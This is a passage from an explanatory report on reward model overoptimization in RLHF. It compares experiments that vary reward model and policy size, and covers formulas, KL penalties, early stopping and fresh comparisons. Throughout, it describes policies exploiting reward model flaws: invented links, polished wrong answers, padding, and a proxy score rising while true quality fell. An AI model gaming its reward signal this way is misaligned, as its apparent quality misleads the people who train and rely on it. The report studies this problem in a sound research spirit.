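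The team also repeated its best-of-256 test, in which the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM picked among a small model's responses, with a 7-billion-parameter version. The larger reward model chose much better responses on Arena Hard. On AlpacaEval, where longer responses scored higher, its advantage appeared only after a correction for length. Of the two benchmarks, only Arena Hard's judging instructions call for concise answers.

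The amount of reward model training that looked best also depended on the measure. Responses picked by the 72-billion-parameter model scored highest on AlpacaEval when it had trained on 0.6 million pairs, while their scores on Arena Hard rose until 10 million. The model's scores on direct tests of subjective preference levelled off at around 3 million. A developer who relied on a single measure could have stopped training far too early.

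Other studies contradict Meta's claim. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) used reinforcement learning to train small T5 language models to answer questions, with separate rewards for relevance, factuality and completeness. Moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than the most accurate ones. This doesn't establish that developers of large models should aim for lower accuracy, because the policies were far smaller than any modern chat model, the tests covered one question-answering dataset, and a small policy may have trouble learning from a reward that a large one could use.

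Benchmark scores are a weaker guide than accuracy on the developer's own data. Liu and colleagues cite four studies that found weak or inverse relationships between RewardBench scores and results from best-of-n selection or policy training. They also compared 31 leading open reward models and found that as RewardBench scores rose from about 80% to above 90%, average scores on seven newer benchmarks did not consistently rise and sometimes fell.

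Part of the reason may be that the leading models were similar. Of the 20 with the highest RewardBench scores, 16 had the same starting model or very similar training data. Several teams modified the loss function for reward models built from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and all of these variants did worse on average than the original. Such small refinements can raise a score on one benchmark without improving the reward model in general.

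### Why accuracy doesn't measure resistance to optimization

Pairwise accuracy weights every pair in a fixed test set equally, but a policy in training produces more of whatever scores highest, so a rare reward model error can matter much more during training than in a test.

For example, suppose that 1% of a policy's responses contain an invented web link, that these responses are worse than the others, and that the reward model always rates them highest. Only about 2% of random test pairs contain exactly one such response, so the flaw lowers the reward model's accuracy by at most 2 points. A reward model that handles links correctly but loses 3 points of accuracy on other pairs would score lower on the test.

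With best-of-n selection, the chosen response has an invented link whenever at least one of the n responses does, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^n.

| Responses per prompt | Chosen responses with an invented link |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 16 | 15% |
| 64 | 47% |
| 256 | 92% |

Reinforcement learning can go further, because the policy learns to write such links more often. The reward model's accuracy on the original test set stays the same, since neither the model nor the test set has changed.

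The flaw might not lower measured accuracy. Bai and colleagues noticed that their crowdworkers often preferred responses with links that didn't work. If the people who label the test set share this preference, a reward model that favors invented links is scored as correct when it predicts their choices. As with InstructGPT's hedging, a larger reward model wouldn't remove the error.

Anthropic's reward models also made rare but confident mistakes. On a set of comparisons testing helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, they scored the better response higher 86% of the time, above the 75% that another group had reported for people. But the largest reward model was confidently wrong on three comparisons, and in all three the better response was an admission of ignorance while the worse one was polished and misleading. In the worst case, when a user asked how American presidential elections work,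 the reward model scored "I don't know" well below a fluent answer that gave the wrong number of electors. Anthropic's researchers had written the bad answer, and it was unlike the model-written replies in the training data. Reinforcement learning can likewise lead a policy to write text unlike anything in that data.

RM-Bench's easy and hard pairs show that a good average can hide a weakness a policy could exploit. The 70-billion-parameter reward model in the Skywork table got 92.1% of the easy pairs right but only 54.0% of the hard ones. An earlier 27-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork scored 94.3% on RewardBench but only 42.1% on RM-Bench's hard pairs, which is worse than guessing. A policy trained against that model could raise its score by improving the style of weak answers.

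Larger reward models made fewer of these mistakes in Liu and colleagues' newer series. From 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the Qwen3 versions' accuracy rose from 90.3% to 91.9% on the easy pairs and from 54.8% to 70.1% on the hard ones. Size helped mainly with an error that optimization tends to exploit, so the gain in average accuracy may understate the value of a larger reward model for training a policy.

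Measuring how much a policy exploits its reward model requires training the policy and having an independent grader score its responses. Bai and colleagues ran a version of this test without collecting new human judgements. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one to train the policy and the other to check it. The two reward models' scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the one used to train the policy gave it higher scores than the other. Because both reward models learned from the same crowdworkers' comparisons, the check could miss errors they shared.

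Crowdworkers' comparisons of successive versions of an Anthropic policy also showed a gap, as the policy improved less than the reward model had predicted. Much of the gap arose because, during training, the reward model scored a single reply to a conversation that other models had conducted, whereas crowdworkers held whole conversations with the policy. The rest may come from errors in the reward model. A test set of earlier replies would not have revealed either cause.

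Some benchmarks now test reward models on best-of-n selection, plotting the true quality of the chosen response against the number of responses, n. On five sets of questions with known answers, quality kept rising with n for nearly all of Skywork's new reward models. The exception was the 1.7-billion-parameter model on graduate-level science questions, though the smaller 0.6-billion-parameter model did not have this problem. These curves measure resistance to optimization more directly than pairwise accuracy does, but only for selection among responses a model has already written.

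## What happens in experiments that vary the two sizes separately?

Four published experiments changed the size of the reward model or the policy while keeping the other fixed. In all four, a larger reward model usually led to a better policy. The results conflict on the effect of policy size. At OpenAI, a larger policy began to get worse at about the same KL divergence as a smaller one. In an experiment from October 2026, a larger policy got worse much sooner than a smaller one, but only with one kind of judge. These experiments are better evidence about size than the training recipes in earlier sections, whose developers changed data, algorithms and reward models at the same time.

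### Anthropic's shared and matched reward models

In the experiment described in the previous section, Bai and colleagues split their human comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one to train a policy and the other to check it. They did this in two sets of runs, each with policies of seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one set, every policy trained against the same 52-billion-parameter reward model, which was the same size as the largest policy and 4,000 times the size of the smallest. In the other set, each policy trained against a reward model of its own size. For a given policy size, the two sets differ only in the size of the reward model used for training.

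Seven reward models of different sizes, trained on the other half of the data, then scored every policy throughout its training. To put the scores on a common scale, the team subtracted each model's average score on several thousand held-out samples.

In both sets, the training and checking reward models gave similar scores at first but later diverged, with the training model giving the higher scores. Small policies trained against small matched reward models eventually scored poorly on the 52B checker compared with policies of the same size trained against the 52B reward model.

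Bai and colleagues conclude that larger reward models are more robust. They also cite the policies' scores after 200,000 training samples, where larger reward models used as checkers scored weak and strong policies further apart. This shows that larger reward models are better at telling policies apart, but it is less direct evidence of robustness than the matched runs, because no policy had trained against the checkers.

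In the same runs, the reward model's score rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy for much of training, a pattern that later work builds on. Bai and colleagues explain this by considering a small change δ in the policy's probabilities. The divergence grows with δ² because it is at its minimum, zero, when the policy hasn't changed. The reward grows with δ because the starting policy hadn't been optimized for reward, so small changes can still improve it. The reward therefore grows with the square root of the divergence, and moving from 1 to 4 nats adds as much reward as moving from 0 to 1.

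When the same reward models trained and scored policies of different sizes, larger policies started with higher scores, but each further unit of √KL added about the same amount to the score at every size. The team suggests that a developer could predict a large policy's eventual reward from its starting score and the rate at which a small policy's score rises with √KL. However, this pattern is in the reward model's score and doesn't show when true quality starts to fall.

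The experiment says little about reward models smaller than the policy, since the ratio was never below 1. It has other limits too:

- Nearly all the comparison data came from 52B models, so the reward models had seen little text like a small policy's. This may explain why the small policies were unstable, and why the team had to cut some runs short.
- Answers could be at most 32 tokens long, against 128 in Anthropic's other runs. A policy had little room to exploit a preference for long answers.
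- Each reward model learned from half the comparisons. By the accuracy formula in the previous section, that costs about 1 percentage point.
- The KL penalty was only 0.001 per nat, so a policy 100 nats from its start lost just 0.1 of reward. Almost nothing held the policies back.

Matching a 52B policy with a 52B reward model did not guarantee that it would avoid overoptimization either. Early in the project, many of Anthropic's policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything even slightly sensitive, for example recommending professional help to users who showed any distress. As a 52B policy trained against a 52B reward model, its harmlessness scores rose to the upper end of the range in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores stayed well within the usual range.

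Bai and colleagues attribute the problem to how they collected the data. On harmful requests, crowdworkers had picked the worse of two replies, so the reward model could learn from the data what to avoid but not what a sophisticated good reply looks like. A larger reward model would have had the same gap in its training data.

### OpenAI's synthetic gold reward model

Gao and colleagues could locate the peak in true quality precisely, because their gold model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, could score as many answers as they needed. It labeled pairs of answers from the policy, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs and kept 10,000 for testing. They left out two smaller proxies because these did little better than chance.

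Most runs used a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, so the ratio of reward model size to policy size ranged from 0.0025 to 2.5. PPO ran without a KL penalty. The team shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1.

The paper gives an example of optimization against a weak proxy, in which a 12-million-parameter proxy picked from a growing number of answers to the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

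| Samples | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado, described as a swirling cloud of air | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole, described as a structural weakness that lets water in | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy reward model scored a nonsensical answer about a tornado above the correct one. The gold score later recovered, because scores on single questions don't follow the smooth trend seen in averages over many questions.

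#### The formulas

Gao and colleagues write d for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and its starting point. They found that the average gold reward followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

R is the gold reward relative to the starting policy, so R = 0 when d = 0. α measures how quickly optimization improves the policy, and β measures how strongly the gains shrink and then reverse as the policy moves away from its starting point. The team fitted α and β separately for each method and each reward model. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives the team tried fitted worse.

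"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" chose its formula for best-of-n sampling using runs of up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats of KL divergence. It then tested the formula on runs of up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the results well. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd. It reaches zero at d = α/2β, so the peak gold reward is α²/4β. (One caption in the paper labels α/2β as the maximum gold score, but by the formula this is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

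With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at d = 1/0.4 = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, where it equals 2.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.25. Reaching 6.25 nats takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. The table compares this curve with one for a better reward model whose β is half as large.

| d | KL divergence (nats) | Gold reward, β = 0.2 | Gold reward, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
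| 2 | 4 | 1.20 | 1.60 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1.25 (peak) | 1.88 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.80 | 2.40 |
| 5 | 25 | 0 | 2.50 (peak) |

Halving β doubles the peak reward and quadruples the divergence at which it occurs. But the two curves differ by only 0.1 at 1 nat, so comparing them at a single early stopping point could miss the difference.

In reinforcement learning, gold reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals β × d. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at d = 4.5, or about 20 nats of KL divergence. Lowering β to 0.3 moves it to d = 10.3, or about 106 nats. A modest reduction in β can therefore allow far more training before gold reward falls.

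#### The effect of reward model size

With the policy and the amount of data fixed, β fell smoothly as the proxy reward model grew, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the team could use the same α for every reward model size, so size affected only β. By the formulas, the peak is then higher and comes later with a larger reward model.

Gao and colleagues explain the constants using Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent random noise. Picking the highest-scoring answers then selects partly for quality and partly for favorable noise. If both are normally distributed and the gold scores have four times the variance of the noise, the gold score rises by 80% of any gain in the proxy score, so it rises more slowly than the proxy but never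 falls. The team sees this effect in α, which is lower than the slope of the proxy score.

Noise of this kind can't produce a peak. The team attributes the decline mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, where the proxy's scores stop tracking quality. They see this effect mostly in β. On this reading, larger reward models are better because their scores keep tracking quality for longer on unfamiliar text.

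A larger reward model may be more robust only because it is more accurate. The team guessed that reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust, whether they reached it with more parameters or more data, and found weak evidence for this. If the guess is right, accuracy is a better guide to robustness than the previous section suggested, at least among models with the same architecture and source of labels.

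#### The effect of policy size

Gao and colleagues also trained a 6-billion-parameter policy and compared it with the 1.2-billion-parameter one. They trained both against the same 12-million-parameter reward model, so the ratio of reward model size to policy size was 0.002 for the larger policy and 0.01 for the smaller. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less before its peak. But the KL divergence at which the gold reward peaked and the gap between the proxy and gold scores were almost the same for both policies. They got similar results with a 3-billion-parameter reward model.

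The 6B policy had also moved less from its starting point than the 1.2B policy after the same number of training steps. One hypothesis is that RLHF reweights the answers the starting policy already gives, putting more weight on those the reward model scores highly. If so, a larger policy starts with a better set of answers, but the reweighting works the same way.

This result is the most direct published evidence against the idea that a bigger policy overoptimizes sooner, but it compares only two policy sizes, a factor of five apart. The gold model was also no larger than the bigger policy. If a capable policy learned to exploit a weakness that the proxy and gold models shared, both would score its answers highly, and the gap between their scores wouldn't reveal the problem.

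Gao and colleagues also note that their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They warn that the formulas may break down for policies that can, and so advise caution about extrapolating.

### Zhipu's policies of up to 200 billion parameters

*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024), a project of Tsinghua University and Zhipu, reports an experiment with much larger policies. The team trained GLM policies of about 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters, and reward models of the same three sizes. They trained each reward model on human preferences for chat and on right-or-wrong labels for math and code. They evaluated the policies on benchmarks such as competition math (MATH), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench).

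These benchmarks are more trustworthy than a second reward model because a policy can't raise its score on a math problem by writing in a more attractive style. However, they cover only part of what RLHF is for.

#### A larger reward model

To test the effect of reward model size, the team held the policy at 9 billion parameters and trained it with PPO against reward models of 9 and 32 billion parameters, using the same data for both. The table shows the results when the policy wrote 4 or 16 answers per prompt during training.

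| Model | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | GSM8K | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 48.2 | 27.8 | 21.0 | 85.3 | 71.4 | 50.7 |
| 9B reward model, 4 answers | 51.4 | 30.1 | 24.0 | 85.0 | 71.0 | 52.3 |
| 32B reward model, 4 answers | 53.5 | 32.6 | 24.3 | 86.5 | 70.4 | 53.5 |
| 9B reward model, 16 answers | 52.8 | 31.5 | 24.3 | 85.5 | 71.1 | 53.0 |
| 32B reward model, 16 answers | 53.3 | 33.0 | 25.0 | 87.2 | 69.4 | 53.6 |

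The 32B reward model gave better results than the 9B one on all four reasoning benchmarks, but its lead in the average score was 1.2 points with 4 answers and only 0.6 with 16. It did worse on MMLU, a set of exam questions that mostly test what a policy learned in pretraining.

On AlignBench, which tests how well answers match people's preferences, the 9B reward model had a clear advantage over the larger one. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have overfitted the noise in the preference data. The result fits the pattern in the previous section, where larger reward models improved most on questions with a correct answer and least on matters of taste.

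The experiments also used the reward models to pick the best of several answers, without training the policy. On reasoning, more samples and larger reward models helped much more with this method than with PPO. A larger reward model could identify good answers that the policy never learned to write reliably.

#### A larger policy

The team then held the reward model fixed at 32B and varied the policy. The average gain on MATH, GPQA and LiveCodeBench fell from 4.4% for the 9B policy to 1.9% for the 200B policy, as the reward-to-policy size ratio fell from 3.6 to 0.16. The reward model may have been too small for the largest policy, but these figures alone don't establish that.

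But the gains also shrank with a 200B reward model, which was at least as large as every policy, so they can't have shrunk only because the reward model was smaller than the policy.

The smaller gain also isn't evidence of overoptimization, which requires true quality to fall as training continues, because the 200B policy still improved. It may have had less room to improve. On the three benchmarks, the 9B policy started at an average of 32.3%, so its 4.4-point gain removed about 6.5% of its errors. If the 200B policy had started at 71%, a gain of 1.9 points would have removed the same share. Alternatively, the reward model may have been unable to rank the larger policy's better answers, or the larger policy may have changed less during the same amount of training.

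Overoptimization could also produce a small final gain. For example, a policy could improve by 6 points, then lose 4 and finish 2 points ahead. Distinguishing this from a small, steady improvement requires scores from throughout training.

Hou and colleagues tracked reward and benchmark scores during PPO, averaged over runs with different reward models and numbers of answers. The reward kept rising, while the benchmark scores rose quickly at first and then levelled off with only marginal further gains. The reward was overstating the policy's progress, but scores on most reasoning tasks plateaued without falling. These curves are for policies of the usual 9B size, so they don't show whether the 200B policy peaked and declined.

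### Reasoning judges and an 8-billion-parameter policy

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (October 2026) provides the clearest case of a larger policy declining sooner. It studies creative writing, where no program can check quality. Its gold evaluator is a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fine-tuned to predict which of two Reddit stories had more votes, which it did correctly for 79% of held-out pairs.

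The gold evaluator then labeled pairs of stories, which the team used to train smaller judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The team trained some judges by supervised fine-tuning to give only a verdict, and others by reinforcement learning to reason in writing before giving one.

The policies had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and were trained with an online version of DPO. At each step, the current policy wrote two stories for each prompt, the judge compared them in both orders to cancel any bias toward the story it read first, and training made the preferred story more likely.

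The team saved the policy's stories every 10 steps for about 460 steps and had the gold evaluator compare them. It converted the results into Elo ratings, in which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons.

#### What larger judges achieved

The team first held the policy at 4 billion parameters and varied the judge's size. The table gives each run's average rating over its five best checkpoints. It also includes two runs in which an 8B policy trained against a 4B judge.

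| Policy | Judge | Judge's output | Average of five best ratings | Step of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 4B | Verdict only | 1467 | 420 |
| 4B | 8B | Verdict only | 1513 | 460 |
| 4B | 14B | Verdict only | 1630 | 430 |
| 4B | 8B | Reasoning, then verdict | 1488 | 460 |
| 4B | 14B | Reasoning, then verdict | 1437 | 440 |
| 8B | 4B | Verdict only | 1645 | 450 |
| 8B | 4B | Reasoning, then verdict | 1402 | About 130 |

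With verdict-only judges, quality kept improving as the judge grew, even at 3.5 times the policy's size. Reasoning judges also improved with size, but less regularly, and the 8B judge beat the 14B one.

The table also shows two ways to split 12 billion parameters between the policy and the judge. With verdict-only judges, an 8B policy and a 4B judge did better than a 4B policy and an 8B judge, by 1645 to 1513. With reasoning judges, the 4B policy and 8B judge did better, by 1488 to 1402. Parameter counts don't measure compute here, since a reasoning judge writes much more text.

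The reasoning judges were more accurate on the fixed set of story pairs at every size, but policies trained with verdict-only judges reached the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. Among saved versions of one 4B reasoning judge, a version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3%. As in several studies in the previous section, accuracy on a fixed test poorly predicted how useful a judge was in training.

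#### What larger policies did

With a 4B reasoning judge, the 0.6B and 1.7B policies peaked near the end of the recorded steps, and the 4B policy peaked around step 320. The 8B policy had the highest peak but also the earliest, around step 130.

The 4B policy was overoptimized in the strict sense. Between steps 320 and 460, the reasoning judge's rating of the policy rose from 1808 to 1972, while the gold rating fell from 803 to 502. A 301-point drop means the gold evaluator would choose the earlier policy's stories about 85% of the time.

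With a verdict-only judge of the same size, the 8B policy was still near its best at step 450. The judge was half the size of the policy in both runs, so relative size can't explain why one run declined at step 130 and the other didn't. The team had also trained the two judges differently, so the difference in how they gave their verdicts, with or without reasoning, may not be the cause.

The researchers behind *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* are careful about this result. They write that larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, but that the curves "do not identify a mechanism" or prove that a larger policy is harmful in itself. There are several grounds for caution:

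- Each curve comes from a single training run, with no repeats from other random starting points.
- The gold evaluator, the judges and the policies all come from the Qwen3 family and may share preferences.
- A high gold rating didn't mean varied writing. In the run with a 4B policy and a 4B verdict-only judge, 94% of the stories at the peak opened with the same line.
- The team asked a much larger Qwen3 model to compare stories from policies trained with the two kinds of judge. It preferred the verdict-only policies in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to even to confirm the gold evaluator's ranking.

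Another problem is that the peak is measured in training steps, and policies of different sizes may move different distances in one step. The surviving records of KL divergence are too heavily processed for the team to rely on. In OpenAI's experiment, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew in proportion to the steps. If the same held here, both policies would have peaked at the same divergence if the 8B policy moved about 2.5 times as far per step as the 4B policy. The early peak could then reflect faster training rather than greater vulnerability.

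### Where the four experiments agree and conflict

| Experiment | Policies | Reward models | Reward-to-policy ratio | Measure of true quality | What a larger policy did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 13M to 52B | 13M to 52B | 1 to 4,000 | Reward models trained on other comparisons | Gained about the same reward per unit of √KL |
| Gao and colleagues | 1.2B and 6B | 3M to 3B | 0.002 to 2.5 | 6B gold reward model | Gained less, peaked at the same KL divergence |
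| Hou and colleagues | 9B to 200B | 9B to 200B | 0.16 to 22 | Benchmarks | Gained less |
| *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* | 0.6B to 8B | 0.6B to 14B | 0.15 to 6.7 | 32B judge trained on Reddit votes | Peaked earlier with a reasoning judge only |

The case for a larger reward model is strong because the benefit appears across four kinds of data and four measures of quality. The exceptions are AlignBench and the 14B reasoning judge, which both involve matters of taste, and MMLU, which mostly tests what a policy learned in pretraining. The benefit continues when the reward model is larger than the policy, which supports Google's choice of a larger reward model for Gemma 2.

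Larger policies gained less from RLHF in the two experiments that measured gains in true quality at different policy sizes, one by OpenAI researchers and one by Zhipu researchers. Neither team found that a larger policy ended up worse than a smaller one.

The two results conflict on when a larger policy starts to decline. OpenAI used the better measure, KL divergence, but compared only two policy sizes. The 2026 experiment covered four sizes but measured training in steps, and its result disappears with a different kind of judge. The experiments also used different algorithms, PPO in one and online DPO in the other. Both results could be correct if larger policies decline at the same KL divergence as smaller ones but reach it in fewer steps, although OpenAI's larger policy diverged more slowly than its smaller one.

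None of these experiments combined a very large policy with a very small reward model. The ratio of reward model size to policy size went as low as 0.002 at OpenAI, but that policy had only 6 billion parameters. Among policies with 200 billion parameters, the lowest ratio was 0.16, almost five times InstructGPT's 0.034.

### A theory in which neither size appears

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, approach the question from the amount of data. They ask how much a policy can gain if its reward model learned from M comparisons and the policy may move at most K nats from its starting point. In their model, the gain in gold reward is at most

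σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward across possible answers, and the theory assumes this reward is normally distributed. p is the chance that an answer in the data is a candidate answer to the current prompt, so it represents how well the comparisons carry over from one prompt to another.

One of the two limits in the bound comes from the KL divergence. For any positive number t, a policy within K nats of its starting point gains at most K/t + tσ²/2 in true quality. This is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). The limit on true quality therefore follows the same square-root pattern that Bai and colleagues saw in reward model scores.

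The other limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data carry no information about any other answer, so its expected quality is only average. Even a policy that finds the best of the 2pM relevant answers gains at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the logarithm is 8.7, so the gain is at most about 4.2σ. Moving the policy beyond about 8.7 nats can't raise this maximum, and it exposes the policy to the reward model's errors. The 8.7-nat limit grows very slowly with data, and doubling it would take about 1.8 billion comparisons.

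Aouad and colleagues also show that some procedures come close to the bound. One compares every pair within a fixed set of about √(2M) answers to get their full ranking, then picks the highest-ranked answer that fits the prompt. As the data and the budget K grow, its gain gets within a factor of about 1.4 of the bound.

#### How well the prediction fits

The team tested the effect of the amount of training data, using NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold reward model. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote all the answers, and the team trained proxy reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, the team recorded the highest average gold reward from best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8 nats.

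The gold model was 17 times the size of the policy, which makes it a more credible stand-in for true quality than a 6B gold model judging a 6B policy.

The peak reward rose in proportion to √(log M), as the theory predicts. With noise-free labels, this form explained 99% of the variation for the two smaller proxies and 97% for the 4B one. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. However, √(log M) and log M are hard to tell apart in these data. For the 0.6B proxy the two fitted almost equally well, and log M fitted slightly better when the labels contained random errors. For the two larger proxies with noise-free labels, √(log M) fitted better by a statistically significant margin.

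#### What this adds about size

The bound doesn't include the policy's parameter count. A larger policy starts from a better average, but the same data support the same number of useful nats for any policy. This agrees with OpenAI's finding that two policy sizes peaked at almost the same divergence. The bound doesn't explain the 8B policy's early peak, which would require either faster movement per step or errors that the theory leaves out.

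The theory also leaves out the reward model's size, and here it seems too simple. With the number of comparisons fixed at 90,000, Gao and colleagues found less overoptimization with larger proxy reward models. The theory may miss this effect because it assumes that the rewards of different answers are unrelated, so that comparing two answers reveals nothing about a third. Real reward models use what they learned in pretraining to generalize to answers they have never seen, and larger ones have learned more.

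The bound covers any method of using the data, so it describes the best possible reward model under its assumptions. An actual reward model can do worse by an amount that depends on its size. The fits allow for this because Aouad and colleagues fitted a separate intercept and slope for each proxy.

The team's tests were limited to reweighting or selecting answers that the 4B model had already written. The team did not train a policy, and it names policy training and human preferences as the next things to test.

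## What besides size limits how far a policy can exploit its reward model?

Developers can limit exploitation by restricting how far training moves the policy, usually with a KL penalty or a short training run. They can also correct the reward model as the policy changes, usually by collecting new human comparisons of the latest policy's answers. Published recipes use these methods to different degrees. A policy trained against a small reward model may therefore turn out well because training moved it only a little, so its success doesn't show that reward model size is unimportant.

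### How hard developers optimized

During PPO, each InstructGPT policy generated 256,000 answers to about 31,000 prompts, or roughly eight per prompt. OpenAI trained on these answers in 500 rounds of 512. Meta trained its Llama 2 policies for 200 to 400 rounds of the same size.

| Policies | Answers written during PPO | KL coefficient β | Comparisons behind the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 1.3B to 175B | 256,000 | 0.02 | Mostly answers from supervised models |
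| Llama 2, 7B and 13B | 102,000 to 205,000 | 0.01 | Weekly batches, using the latest policies |
| Llama 2, 34B and 70B | 102,000 to 205,000 | 0.005 | Weekly batches, using the latest policies |
| Anthropic's robustness tests, 13M to 52B | More than 150,000 | 0.001 | A fixed dataset |

The number of answers is only a rough guide to how hard a developer optimized, because the learning rate and the penalty also affect how far a policy moves. Meta's count also leaves out earlier optimization. Meta trained the first versions of its policy by rejection sampling alone, fine-tuning on the highest-scored of several answers to each prompt. It later ran PPO on a policy already trained that way. If Meta picked the best of 100 answers, the largest number it plotted, the chosen answers would be at most 3.6 nats from the distribution they came from. Only the 70B policy generated these answers, and the smaller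 policies learned from its best ones.

The KL penalty coefficients (β) of different companies aren't directly comparable either. The penalty is subtracted from the reward model's score, so the same β is half as strong if the scores are spread twice as widely. Meta rescaled its scores to a standard spread before applying the penalty, while OpenAI only shifted the average to zero. The coefficients within Llama 2 are comparable, and Meta used a smaller β for its larger policies than for its smaller ones. Touvron and colleagues list the two values without explaining the difference.

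### What the KL penalty does

Ouyang and colleagues added the KL penalty to reduce overoptimization. Touvron and colleagues found it made training more stable and reduced cases where the reward model gave high scores to answers that people rated poorly. Bai and colleagues thought they might not have needed it, since their policies usually stayed within 100 nats of the starting policy.

A short calculation shows how β sets a limit. For much of training, the reward model's score rises in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, as Bai and colleagues found. If d is that square root and the score rises by s for each unit of d, then

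total reward = s × d − β × d²

This is largest at d = s/(2β), so PPO gains nothing by moving the policy further than (s/(2β))² nats. The table uses s = 0.2 as an illustration.

| β | Value of d with the highest total reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 25 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.005 | 20 | 400 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 10,000 |

When the score follows the square-root pattern, halving β quadruples the divergence the penalty allows. If this pattern held for Llama 2 with the same s at every size, the 34B and 70B policies, which had half the β of the 7B and 13B ones, could have diverged four times as far. But training may end long before a policy reaches that limit, and the score stops following the pattern at high divergence.

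A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, but it doesn't make the reward model more accurate. In Gao and colleagues' synthetic experiments, the penalty made the gold reward level off sooner, but at a given divergence the gold reward was no better than without the penalty. The effect resembled stopping the run early, although the team cautioned that the result could depend on their training settings.

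In their main experiments, Coste and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against 44-million-parameter reward models, a reward-model-to-policy ratio of 0.03, which is close to InstructGPT's lowest. They mislabeled 25% of the reward models' training pairs to imitate disagreement among human labelers. With a single reward model, a penalty coefficient (β) of 0.2 prevented overoptimization, but the policy ended up with a much lower gold reward than it could have reached. A developer with a weak reward model can therefore use a strong penalty to avoid the decline in gold reward, but must give up much of the improvement. A paper that reports only one finished policy would not show this trade-off.

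### Stopping early

Stopping PPO early limits exploitation and saves compute. Touvron and colleagues decided when to stop by evaluating the policy on held-out prompts. Each round took about 330 seconds for the 70B policy, so a full run lasted 18 to 37 hours.

How well this works depends on who or what judges the answers. If the reward model used in training also scores the held-out prompts, the developer can detect a policy that has memorized good answers to the training prompts. But a policy that has learned to pad its answers will pad them on new prompts too, and the same reward model will still score them highly, so the developer gets no signal to stop training.

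Meta used its latest reward models to choose among candidate policies because this was cheap and fast, then had people evaluate the major versions. To test the reward models, it had three annotators rate answers on a seven-point scale, and the reward models' scores matched the ratings well. This supports using the scores to compare policies of that generation, but it is weaker evidence that the scores are accurate for a policy trained much longer against the same reward model.

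### Fresh comparisons of the latest policy

New human comparisons can correct the reward model where the policy has started to exploit it. If the policy has learned to pad its answers, annotators see the padding in the next batch and reject it. A reward model trained on that batch can learn when extra length stops helping.

Meta collected comparisons every week. Touvron and colleagues warn that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when the policy's answers change, so they gathered new data from the latest policy before each round of training. The two answers in a pair came from different versions of the model, with different randomness settings. Including the previous version in the next batch let the team check for regressions without collecting separate comparisons.

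Anthropic also updated its reward models and policies roughly weekly to supply the high-quality answers that its earlier data lacked. The team used its best policy to collect new comparisons, added them to the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies on the combined data. Reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied, so the team collected data from several saved versions at once.

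Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies from this process, but the updated policy also had about 20% more data and better training settings. Bai and colleagues then ran a controlled test with two 52B policies, training the reward model for each on about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons. One reward model learned only from comparisons of early models' answers. The other learned from about 15,000 comparisons each from early models, best-of-n selection, and policies trained with reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained against the mixed-data reward model. Reward model size and policy size were the same in both runs, so the gain came from the data.

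Repeated updates can cause other problems. The third version of Llama 2's policy became worse at rhyming after learning only from answers written by the version before it. Meta then began including the best answers from all earlier versions and reports that this fixed the problem, but gives no figures. Fresh data also can't correct an error that annotators share, such as the Anthropic crowdworkers' preference for invented links.

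InstructGPT relied on this safeguard much less, because few of its comparisons came from PPO policies. The KL penalty and the limited length of the PPO run therefore mattered more.

### Checking against a second reward model

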